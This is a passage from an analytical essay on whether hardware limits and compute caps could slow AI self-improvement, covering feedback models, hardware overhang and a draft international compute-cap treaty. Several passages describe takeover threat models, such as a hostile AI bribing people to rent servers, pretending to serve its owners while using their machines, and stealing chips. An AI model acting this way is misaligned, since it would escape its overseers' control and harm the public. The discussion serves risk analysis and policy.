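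There is little evidence about how much hardware a gain in quality takes. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people can do science that no number of chimpanzees could do. Nobody knows whether another threefold increase, with the right changes in design, would have a comparable effect or only produce a somewhat better scientist. The comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of organisation, and it leaves out what people learn from earlier generations.

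The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea because intelligence has no clear definition across species and doesn't lie on a single scale. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers with a joke from a 2017 paper, which uses the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. A long, thin snake is hard to compare with a person for size, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger. This reply works against the claim that superintelligence is a meaningless term, but it doesn't show that a computer of limited size could exceed people in intelligence as clearly as a jumbo jet exceeds them in size.

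Even a small gain in quality might be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Spanish conquistadors, who overpowered other societies without having different brains. Smallpox and many local allies also helped the Spaniards, which weakens the example a little, but it still shows that one group of humans can defeat another without being smarter.

### What a machine could do at its limit

*What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, a 2010 LessWrong post, assumes that hardware limits exist and considers what would happen next, whereas most arguments about these limits are about whether they exist. The post describes one case in which hardware stops improving and another in which software stops improving because no better version of the program exists.

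The post describes a hypothetical supercomputer that starts at 10²⁰ operations per second and improves itself until it hits a hard limit at 10²⁵. That would be far too slow for the most ambitious task the author considers, working out what humanity would want if it were wiser, which the author assumes needs 10³⁶. It might still be fast enough to take over cars, satellites and factories, or to manipulate political leaders. The author admits that the numbers are probably wrong by many orders of magnitude. Colossus 2 is already faster than the hypothetical machine's starting speed, and the 10²⁵ limit is about 4,500 times faster than Colossus 2.

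The exact numbers matter little because the argument depends only on the assumption that taking control of the world requires less computing than the limit allows. The post gives little evidence for this beyond the poor state of computer security, and it concedes that better security might keep people in control of their machines. But anyone who finds the limit reassuring has to assume that takeover requires more computing than the limit allows, and has no better evidence for that.

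A hard limit on AI ability could even make matters worse. The post suggests building a "shield" AI whose only job would be to stop other systems from seizing the world's computers, but adds that if the shield were already close to the limit, people might never be able to build anything strong enough to remove it. The same would be true of a hostile system that reached that level first. Without a hard limit, a later and better machine might defeat it.

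### Whether a million copies do a million times the work

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a few companies each ran a million copies of their best systems, there would be "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. He was worried about who chooses their values, but the point applies to their judgement too. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *r*, averaging the answers of N copies is only as good as averaging

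N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent advisers.

The copies' similarity matters less when they can easily check an answer, such as by running a program to see if it works. It can also be an advantage. Human organisations put a lot of effort into getting people with different aims to cooperate, and Bostrom listed shared goals and memories among the strengths of digital minds. People could still exploit a blind spot that all the copies shared, if they found it.

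Some work also has to happen in order. If a fraction *s* of a project must be done step by step and N workers can share the rest, the project goes at most

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/N)

times as fast as with one worker. When *s* is 5%, even a million copies finish it less than 20 times sooner. Faster thinking helps here in a way that extra copies don't. If the ordered steps consist of thought, copies that also think 50 times as fast raise the limit from 20 to 1,000.

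One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* thought that extra scientists now contribute almost nothing. Using four lists of important advances, the commenter found that the number of advances per scientist fell by three or four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed scientists' limited attention for each other's work. Another commenter, who did experiments on graphene, replied that the easy discoveries are made first, since the first graphene experiment was fairly simple and later ones required a precise stack of several layers. The second commenter also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. If limited attention is the main problem, it should slow machines that can share what they have read less than it slows people, but if the remaining problems are harder, they will be harder for machines too.

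The need for physical experiments is harder to overcome. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road can have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor add that drug trials and experiments with economic policy have to involve people, and that society won't and shouldn't allow such experiments to expand very quickly.

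The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers can drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because the software learned too little from each hour of driving, and future systems may learn as efficiently as people or more so. That is a good answer for driving, but efficient learning doesn't shorten a clinical trial in which doctors must wait five years to see who survives. Amodei also accepts that the physical world may limit how fast such systems get results. But stealing passwords or writing fraudulent messages involves very little such waiting, so slow experiments would delay new medicines more than they would delay many attacks.

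### Ability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection would apply even to a machine with unlimited hardware. They argue that power, "the ability to modify one's environment", matters rather than intelligence, and that greater capability doesn't automatically bring more power. AI does good or harm when people use it, and laws, employers and habits control how they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Kalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that people who fear superintelligence treat greater power as the almost inevitable result of greater capability, while Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions can prevent it.

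The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals have been slow to adopt official AI tools, yet 76% of doctors in one study said they used ChatGPT when making clinical decisions. AI companies, governments and armed forces may give their AI systems important work even faster. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI an ordinary technology.

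Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that a hostile system could get computing power without permission. It could bribe or threaten people into renting servers in their own names, or pretend to work for its owners while using their machines for its own plans. If people deliberately ran very few AI systems, he thinks one that escaped might be even more dangerous, because it would have plenty of computing power to take and few rivals for it. He calls these scenarios speculative, but his claim that a fairly small hidden site could hold a huge population of AIs fits the figures above. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, a 100-megawatt site could run about 230,000 copies if each needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but only 2,300 if each needed 10¹⁷.

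The distinction between ability and power is most convincing where a system needs somebody's approval, as it does to treat patients or run a power station. It is weaker where the system can use theft or deception instead, though even then it needs money, equipment or accomplices, and people can make those harder to obtain. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the systems themselves. This supports strengthening those outside limits, but it is no reason to expect the hardware to protect people without them.

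## Whether hardware can hold back self-improvement

An AI system that can do AI research could help build a better system, which could then do better research. Hardware limits might not stop this process at any particular level, but they could slow it enough for people to react. How much they slow it depends on how the system improves.

- **Better software on the same chips.** A change to the tools and instructions around a finished model can take hours or days. An improvement that requires training a new model takes weeks or months at present.
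- **Better chips.** Even if an AI could design a chip instantly, an existing factory needs about three months to make an advanced one, and new designs usually need testing and correction. Half a year is probably the shortest realistic delay, and a year or more is normal.
- **More factories and power.** A new factory for advanced chips usually takes two years or more to build. Data centres can be quicker. In 2024 the company xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into a cluster of 100,000 H100s in about four months, but it bought chips that existing factories could already make.

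### Fast and slow feedback

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as an open question. He argues that it depends on how much further improvement an AI gets from using each gain in ability to improve itself.

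He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to k new ones. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi let k reach 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of other atoms. The prompt neutrons, which came out immediately, gave a k of only 0.9946, so the reaction would have died out without the late ones. If prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

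Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can keep improving quickly without waiting for new chip factories. In the nuclear reactor analogy, software improvements are the prompt neutrons and new chips are the delayed neutrons. If software gains can sustain self-improvement by themselves, slow factories hardly matter. Otherwise, self-improvement may still accelerate, but only as fast as people can make chips.

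Yudkowsky thinks human evolution is evidence for high returns. Our ancestors' brains grew only about fourfold in five million years, so large gains in intelligence didn't require exponentially more hardware. If extra thinking had quickly stopped being useful, each improvement in the brain's efficiency would have led to a smaller brain that used less energy, but brains grew larger. Yudkowsky admits that this reveals very little about how large the returns are. Cannell thinks evolution's long search has instead left little room for software gains on fixed hardware.

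*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar number, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. In that model, the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be rapid while the number is still below 1. Fast progress alone therefore doesn't show whether the number has passed 1.

### Returns to software research

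In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson consider what happens if AI takes over all AI research while the amount of hardware stays fixed. They start with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Every two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs.

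Suppose one AI writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of the number of AIs takes two papers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the next takes six papers, which two AIs write in three months. The one after that takes 18, which four AIs write in four and a half months, so progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. These times add up to eight months, so progress in the model becomes infinite by then. No real process would do that, but it could speed up a great deal before something stopped it.

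Eth and Davidson express the difference as r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. A software doubling means that the same chips can do twice as much research, by running more copies or better ones. The effort each doubling takes then grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), while the AI workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

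times as long as the last. Above r = 1 this factor is less than 1 and progress speeds up. Below r = 1 progress slows down. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the results are as follows.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,024-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 2.5 years | 84 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 10 months | 4.4 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 months | 10 months |
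| 2 | 29% shorter | 84 days | 99 days |

An r below 1 is therefore not very reassuring if the first few doublings are quick. Eth and Davidson think a 30-fold gain in a year might roughly match the current pace of improvement in leading AI systems, including gains from new hardware, but it would start from systems that could already do AI research.

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best way to use limited resources), 1.6 for how much data a program needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson adjust upwards to about 1 to 4, because these figures leave out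 gains from better tools around a model and from entirely new abilities.

All of these gains happened while researchers were getting more and faster chips, and some may have depended on that. Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed. Both adjustments are judgements, and the final range leaves the speed of progress largely uncertain. In the table, a thousandfold gain takes about three months at one end of the range and most of a century at the other.

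Training time could also slow self-improvement. If every improvement requires a new model and each model takes two months to train, adding researchers won't by itself shorten the wait. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. With a 30-fold gain, for instance, they could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Training time would then delay an acceleration but not necessarily prevent it.

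No value of r can last forever, because software for a fixed machine must eventually run out of possible improvements. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, treat the distance to that limit as one of three main unknowns, along with r and the initial speed-up from automating research. Some limits may be close, such as the limit on gains from using chip capacity that software now wastes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that gains can stall if AI improves only part of the process. If training has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can't fall by more than half.

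### When research needs experiments

The main objection to predictions of fast software growth is that AI researchers learn what works by training models, which requires chips. A million brilliant researchers sharing one small cluster might spend most of their time waiting to use it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the problem with a standard formula from economics:

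F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the effective amount of research, K the computing available for experiments, and L the labour, whether human or AI. The weight γ reflects how much computing matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing, companies will use about σ% more computing per worker. Labour and computing are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).)

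Suppose γ is one half, K, L and F all start at 1, and AI then multiplies labour by 100 while the number of chips stays the same.

- If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and F = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98. Research less than doubles, and even unlimited labour could only double it.
- If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)² = 30.25. Research speeds up 30-fold, and more labour would speed it up further.

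Labour and chips can be complements without chips slowing research much. At σ = 0.9, with the same γ, a million times as much labour would still speed up research about 88-fold, and no amount of labour could speed it up more than 512-fold. That limit rules out an explosion in the mathematical sense, but it is too high to give people much protection.

Whitfill and Wu put this formula into an equation for the quality of algorithms, A:

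rate of improvement of A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a constant, φ measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier, and λ accounts for duplicated work when many researchers work at once. When σ is above 1, growth is explosive if φ + λ is above 1, which is the same condition as r above 1. When σ is below 1, explosive growth requires φ alone to be above 1. Discoveries would then have to make later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, so the plausibility of an explosion depends heavily on σ.

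Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing got cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. This gives σ = 2.58, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes. But leading models also grew, so an experiment at close to full scale needed more computing. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of such experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing, they got σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

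The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training computing in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. A later estimate, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, puts 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year in final training runs and 90% in experiments. The two sources may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates of σ could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong.

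The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Eth and Davidson think they may not have to. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for an experiment of a given size, and OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from runs that used less than a thousandth of its computation. AI researchers could also find mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or work on tools and instructions that need no large training run. Dettmers's simple repairs to a small model's output are a good example of this last kind of work.

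Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest algorithmic gains of the past decade appear only at large scale, so small experiments might have missed them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case of this dependence on scale, in which capability equals training computing T multiplied by either T or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. If T is 100, raising the quality from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising it further has no effect without more chips. If real algorithms behave even roughly like this, fixed hardware would strongly limit self-improvement.

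Some models of self-improvement don't test whether hardware can hold it back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines when AI can replace human researchers, but it deliberately leaves out limits on the computing power available for training and experiments. It therefore can't rule out that a shortage of chips would hold back progress.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

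In September 2026, Tom Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and eight other economists used recent data to check whether AI progress had become self-sustaining. By this they meant that it would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing. (Two of them explain in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that METR wants to know whether to expect abilities to grow faster.) Their condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* multiplies three quantities:

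return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the effort put into it. Both are assumed to have been tripling each year, which gives a return of 1. A 2.7-fold rise in software efficiency adds 6.5 points on Epoch AI's ECI scale. With a return of 1, progress is self-sustaining if each extra point makes research at least 15% (1 ÷ 6.5) more productive.

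Cunningham and his co-authors estimate that each additional point in a model's score actually raises engineers' productivity by at most about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clearly measurable help. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, and this is an upper limit because Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

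The threshold depends on the assumed return to research, so the margin is less secure than it looks. Ho guesses that software progress of all kinds is tenfold a year, which implies a return of 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% gain. But the 9% overstates the gain in research as a whole, since faster engineers don't produce more chips for experiments. If staff account for a third of research costs, as an older estimate for training models suggests, a fourfold gain in their productivity over the 16 points raises research effort by only about 3% a point. On these figures, the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining, even with the lower threshold. The gain from the latest models could still be much larger than the 16-point average, and the economists think the feedback is getting stronger.

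The companies' other measurements point the same way, but most measure activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with Claude's, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

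Spending more on AI and writing more code don't necessarily produce better models. The reported gains are also smaller outside the laboratories. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

The NanoGPT speedrun shows how much software can improve on fixed hardware and how little AI has contributed so far. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, always using eight H100 GPUs. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours, or less than three years of work for one person. Six AI models that started from an already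 very fast version made only small improvements, although METR let each spend up to $10,000.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents that do AI research to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it will quickly clear them, but people will still have to pick the rest. If AI agents were limited in the same way, their burst of easy improvements would soon fade unless later models could make harder ones.

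### Chips, memory and power

If software alone can't sustain self-improvement, the speed of hardware growth matters more. The total computing power of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. The computing used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010. If software efficiency also triples each year, the product of the two grows 12- to 15-fold a year. ECI scores rise with the logarithm of that product, so if hardware growth stopped while software continued at the same pace, abilities would still improve at about two-fifths of the present rate. The slowdown would be greater if software progress needs a growing supply of chips for experiments.

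AI might speed up chip design too. Eth and Davidson report that the cost of computing has historically halved about seven times for each doubling of total hardware research, or five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They caution that these figures may be too high, but the figures imply better returns than software research has had. If Dettmers is right that chips have almost stopped improving, those returns are now mostly gone. Even if he is wrong, each new chip has to be manufactured before it can help design the next one.

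Memory chips are a more immediate constraint, since AI chips are of little use without large amounts of fast memory. Gwern's *‘AI hardware’ directory* lists a 2025 announcement by the memory maker Micron that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand, which Gwern says was in favour of memory for AI. A company can switch production lines from consumers to AI customers faster than it can build a factory, but it can switch each line only once.

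Power may be easier to find than people expect. An essay by Anson Ho and others is subtitled "Why Power Is Less of a Bottleneck Than You Think". Local opposition has been a real but small obstacle so far. In the United States, it led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion, less than a tenth of what the world now spends on AI infrastructure in one year.

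A better model can bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and his co-authors show that this economic feedback adds to the feedback from software, so the two together can sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. The slower of the two would then largely set the pace, as in Fermi's reactor. While this lasted, chips would limit how fast AI improved but wouldn't stop it from improving.

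### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is existing hardware that better software could put to use at once. If a developer finds a way to do the same work with a tenth of the computing, every chip it owns can do ten times as much of that work, without any new factory. Getting the same benefit by adding chips would take about 23 months at the recent rate of growth.

The benefit of an improvement grows with the existing stock of chips because it applies to all of them. A tenfold improvement gives someone with 1,000 chips the equivalent of 9,000 more, and gives the owner of Colossus 2 the equivalent of about ten million more H100s. A slow chip industry would hold back self-improvement much more if the world had few chips to begin with.

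A developer, or an AI acting on its own, could also rent, buy or steal chips already in use. All the AI chips sold by the end of March 2026 together have about 18 times the computing power of Colossus 2. Taking over all of them would be like getting two and a half years of growth at once. Nobody could do that unnoticed, but even a small part of them would be a large increase for anyone starting with a modest cluster.

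More hardware might also change whether self-improvement works at all. Yudkowsky imagines a design that improves itself only slightly on an ordinary machine, until an incautious group, excited by the early results, runs it with 100,000 times as much computing power. The extra hardware could make every later improvement more valuable and raise k from below 1 to above 1. He says he can't estimate how likely this is, but the possibility means that a program's failure to improve itself on a small machine would not prove it harmless on a large one.

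The size of the overhang when AI first automates its own research depends on how much computing power the first automated researchers need. Eth and Davidson estimate that the hardware used to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, rising to many millions within a few years. However, the first systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds to do what a person does in one. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people, not many more than a large AI company already employs.

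If the available hardware fell short by a factor of 1,000, it would hold back self-improvement at first, though perhaps not for long. Eth and Davidson think software efficiency doubles about every six months. At that rate, better software would make up the shortfall in about five years. If the AI researchers sped this up to one doubling a month, it would take ten months.

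## Caps on computing as a deliberate safeguard

If the physical limits on computing aren't low enough, governments could set a lower one by law. They would have to enforce it with inspections and penalties, but they could choose the level and lower it later.

Existing laws mostly set reporting thresholds rather than caps. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires developers who use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish safety information and report critical incidents. Under both laws, a developer who meets these duties may still train a model of any size.

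A cap can apply to the hardware someone holds or to a single training run. A hardware cap limits how fast someone can compute, but they can keep computing for as long as they like. A training cap limits the total computation used to train a model, but not the computation used to run it afterwards.

### Berglas's proposal

Anthony Berglas (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, argued for limiting hardware because he thought nobody could limit software. He reasoned that once researchers got close to building a highly capable AI, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world might complete it, but making chips takes large teams, huge investments and extremely precise machinery. He compared chips to nuclear fuel, which is much harder to make than the bomb that uses it.

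He wanted governments to ban the production of faster chips. Ideally, they would also destroy existing ones and go back to 10-megahertz processors with 1 megabyte of memory, about the power of a desktop computer in 1990. He thought such machines could do nearly everything useful except run games with high-definition graphics. This limit would exclude even the 286 with 16 MB of memory that Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could turn into a human-level mind.

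Berglas expected his ban to delay disaster by a few decades or centuries. He also worried that it was already too late, because people could link ordinary computers together. He roughly estimated that a machine 10,000 times faster than a desktop computer would match the brain.

Later proposals target AI training more directly. Andrea Miotti and a co-author drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Four researchers at MIRI wrote the most detailed plan so far.

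### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, each with a veto. Its limits would last until people can develop superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They accept that the political will for this doesn't exist yet and call their numbers best guesses.

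The agreement limits training as follows. The last column shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each limit at 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | 18 days |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 5 years |
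| Further training of an existing model, more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than 6 months |

For a run in the middle band, the developer has to hand over the code, give inspectors access to the data, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both agree in writing before the run starts.

The ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold and a hundredth of California's. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than that, including DeepSeek-V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, since many have public weights that nobody can recall. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from improving them much. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, and because better algorithms will make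 future models more capable at the same size.

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a declared and monitored facility. This limit equals 15,824 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers. *Article II*, an earlier version on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives 15,840 because it rounds up the speed of each chip, and notes that this is twice the limit the book calls clearly safe.

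The newer version adds a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the amount on 16 H100s, to make it harder to train a model across many small sites. About 53 RTX 4090 gaming cards would reach the limit, so it would affect few hobbyists. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links between machines totalling more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a task together.

Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues think it would be easy to find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Satellites and power records are therefore unlikely to reveal clusters near the limit, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reporting, police work and informants.

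New chips are easier to track because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. The coalition would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared site and could limit the number of chips made each year.

At those sites, companies could still run existing models. Inspectors might use cameras, measure electricity use, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator reported it honestly. They could also require slow connections between chips, since training a model usually needs much faster connections than running one.

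Such monitoring has to be continuous. At 40% of its peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 19 minutes. A real training run would take longer, but an inspector who arrived the next day could still be too late. If a country breaks the rules, the agreement provides for diplomacy and sanctions first and allows sabotage or military strikes on data centres as a last resort.

### Why the agreement restricts research

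A cap on computing protects people less as software improves. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. To keep abilities below the same level, the coalition would have to reduce the limit on unmonitored hardware just as fast, from 16 H100s to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and one after two and a half. Eventually the limit would have to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues aren't sure anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

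Algorithmic progress can come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach other than deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) might need far fewer chips from the start.

For these reasons, the agreement also restricts research on:

- better ways to train general-purpose models
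- training spread across many sites, or designed to get around the limits
- new ways to make AI chips
- faster or more efficient AI chips, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide because it would use less electricity.

Research on particular uses, such as finding new drugs, would remain legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

The coalition would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in some organisations. It would also offer asylum to people who report violations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to track. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A few people developing an unusual idea on ordinary computers might well go unnoticed.

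Some software progress would therefore probably continue. The coalition would test models from the monitored band to see whether models of a given size were becoming more capable. If they were, the coalition's director could immediately lower the limits for 30 days, and the governing council would decide whether to keep the change. This is a reasonable response to slow progress, but each reduction would make the remaining illegal clusters smaller and harder to find. Lowering the limits would help much less against a sudden, unreported breakthrough.

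### How long a cap would last

A worked example shows how quickly better software could erode the hardware limit if research continued. At 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP

in a year. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 100 times as much. The table shows how long it would take, at each of the published rates for training, before a year's work on the permitted cluster was enough to match GPT-4. It also shows how soon the coalition would have to reduce the limit to a single H100 to keep abilities at the same level.

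| Source of the rate | Fall per year | 100-fold gap closes in | Limit must fall to one H100 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 10 years | 6.1 years |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 6.2 years | 3.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| Ho's best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2 years | 1.2 years |
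| Scher's catch-up study, median | 16-fold | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| Scher's catch-up study, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.1 years | 8 months |

If the computing needed to match GPT-4 has fallen by more than about 3.6-fold a year since its release in March 2023, the gap had already closed by October 2026. Aaron Scher, whose catch-up study supplies the last two rows, also helped draft the agreement. He predicted that 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by September 2026, and the permitted cluster could perform almost exactly that much computation in a year.

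The number format chips use matters less than the rate of progress. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% of peak speed, so by their figures the same cluster could reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years rather than five. At threefold progress a year, that 2.5-fold difference would make every date about ten months earlier.

The limit would still have some use. GPT-4 hasn't caused a catastrophe, and the largest training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 2,500 years' work on 16 H100s. At threefold progress a year, it would take about seven years to reduce that to one year's work, and at sixfold a little over four. The agreement would also slow progress by banning research and new large models. The highest rates in the table depend partly on distillation, which the ban on new large models would restrict, although people could still distil existing ones.

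Someone could also buy many clusters that are each just within the limit. A hundred would cost about $50 million and together do enough computation in a year to train GPT-4. To train one model on all of them, the owner would have to break the rule against clusters working on a task together and find a way to train well over slow connections. The restrictions on research into distributed training therefore matter as much as the limit on each cluster.

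### A dangerous system might fit under the cap

Since nobody knows the hardware threshold, nobody can be sure any particular cap is low enough. Byrnes's and Cannell's estimates lead to very different conclusions about a cap of 16 H100s.

If a human-level system needs as little computing as Byrnes thinks, and learns as efficiently as a person, a cluster of 16 H100s could do the 6.3 × 10²² FLOP of training in less than four months. The agreement would require the developer to get approval, but the cluster would be small enough to escape monitoring, so the developer could ignore the rule. The finished system might run on a gaming PC.

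Cannell's estimates make the limit look much safer. He thinks training takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the same cluster 5 to 500 years. A system that needed 100 terabytes of memory would also need 78 times what the agreement allows outside monitored sites.

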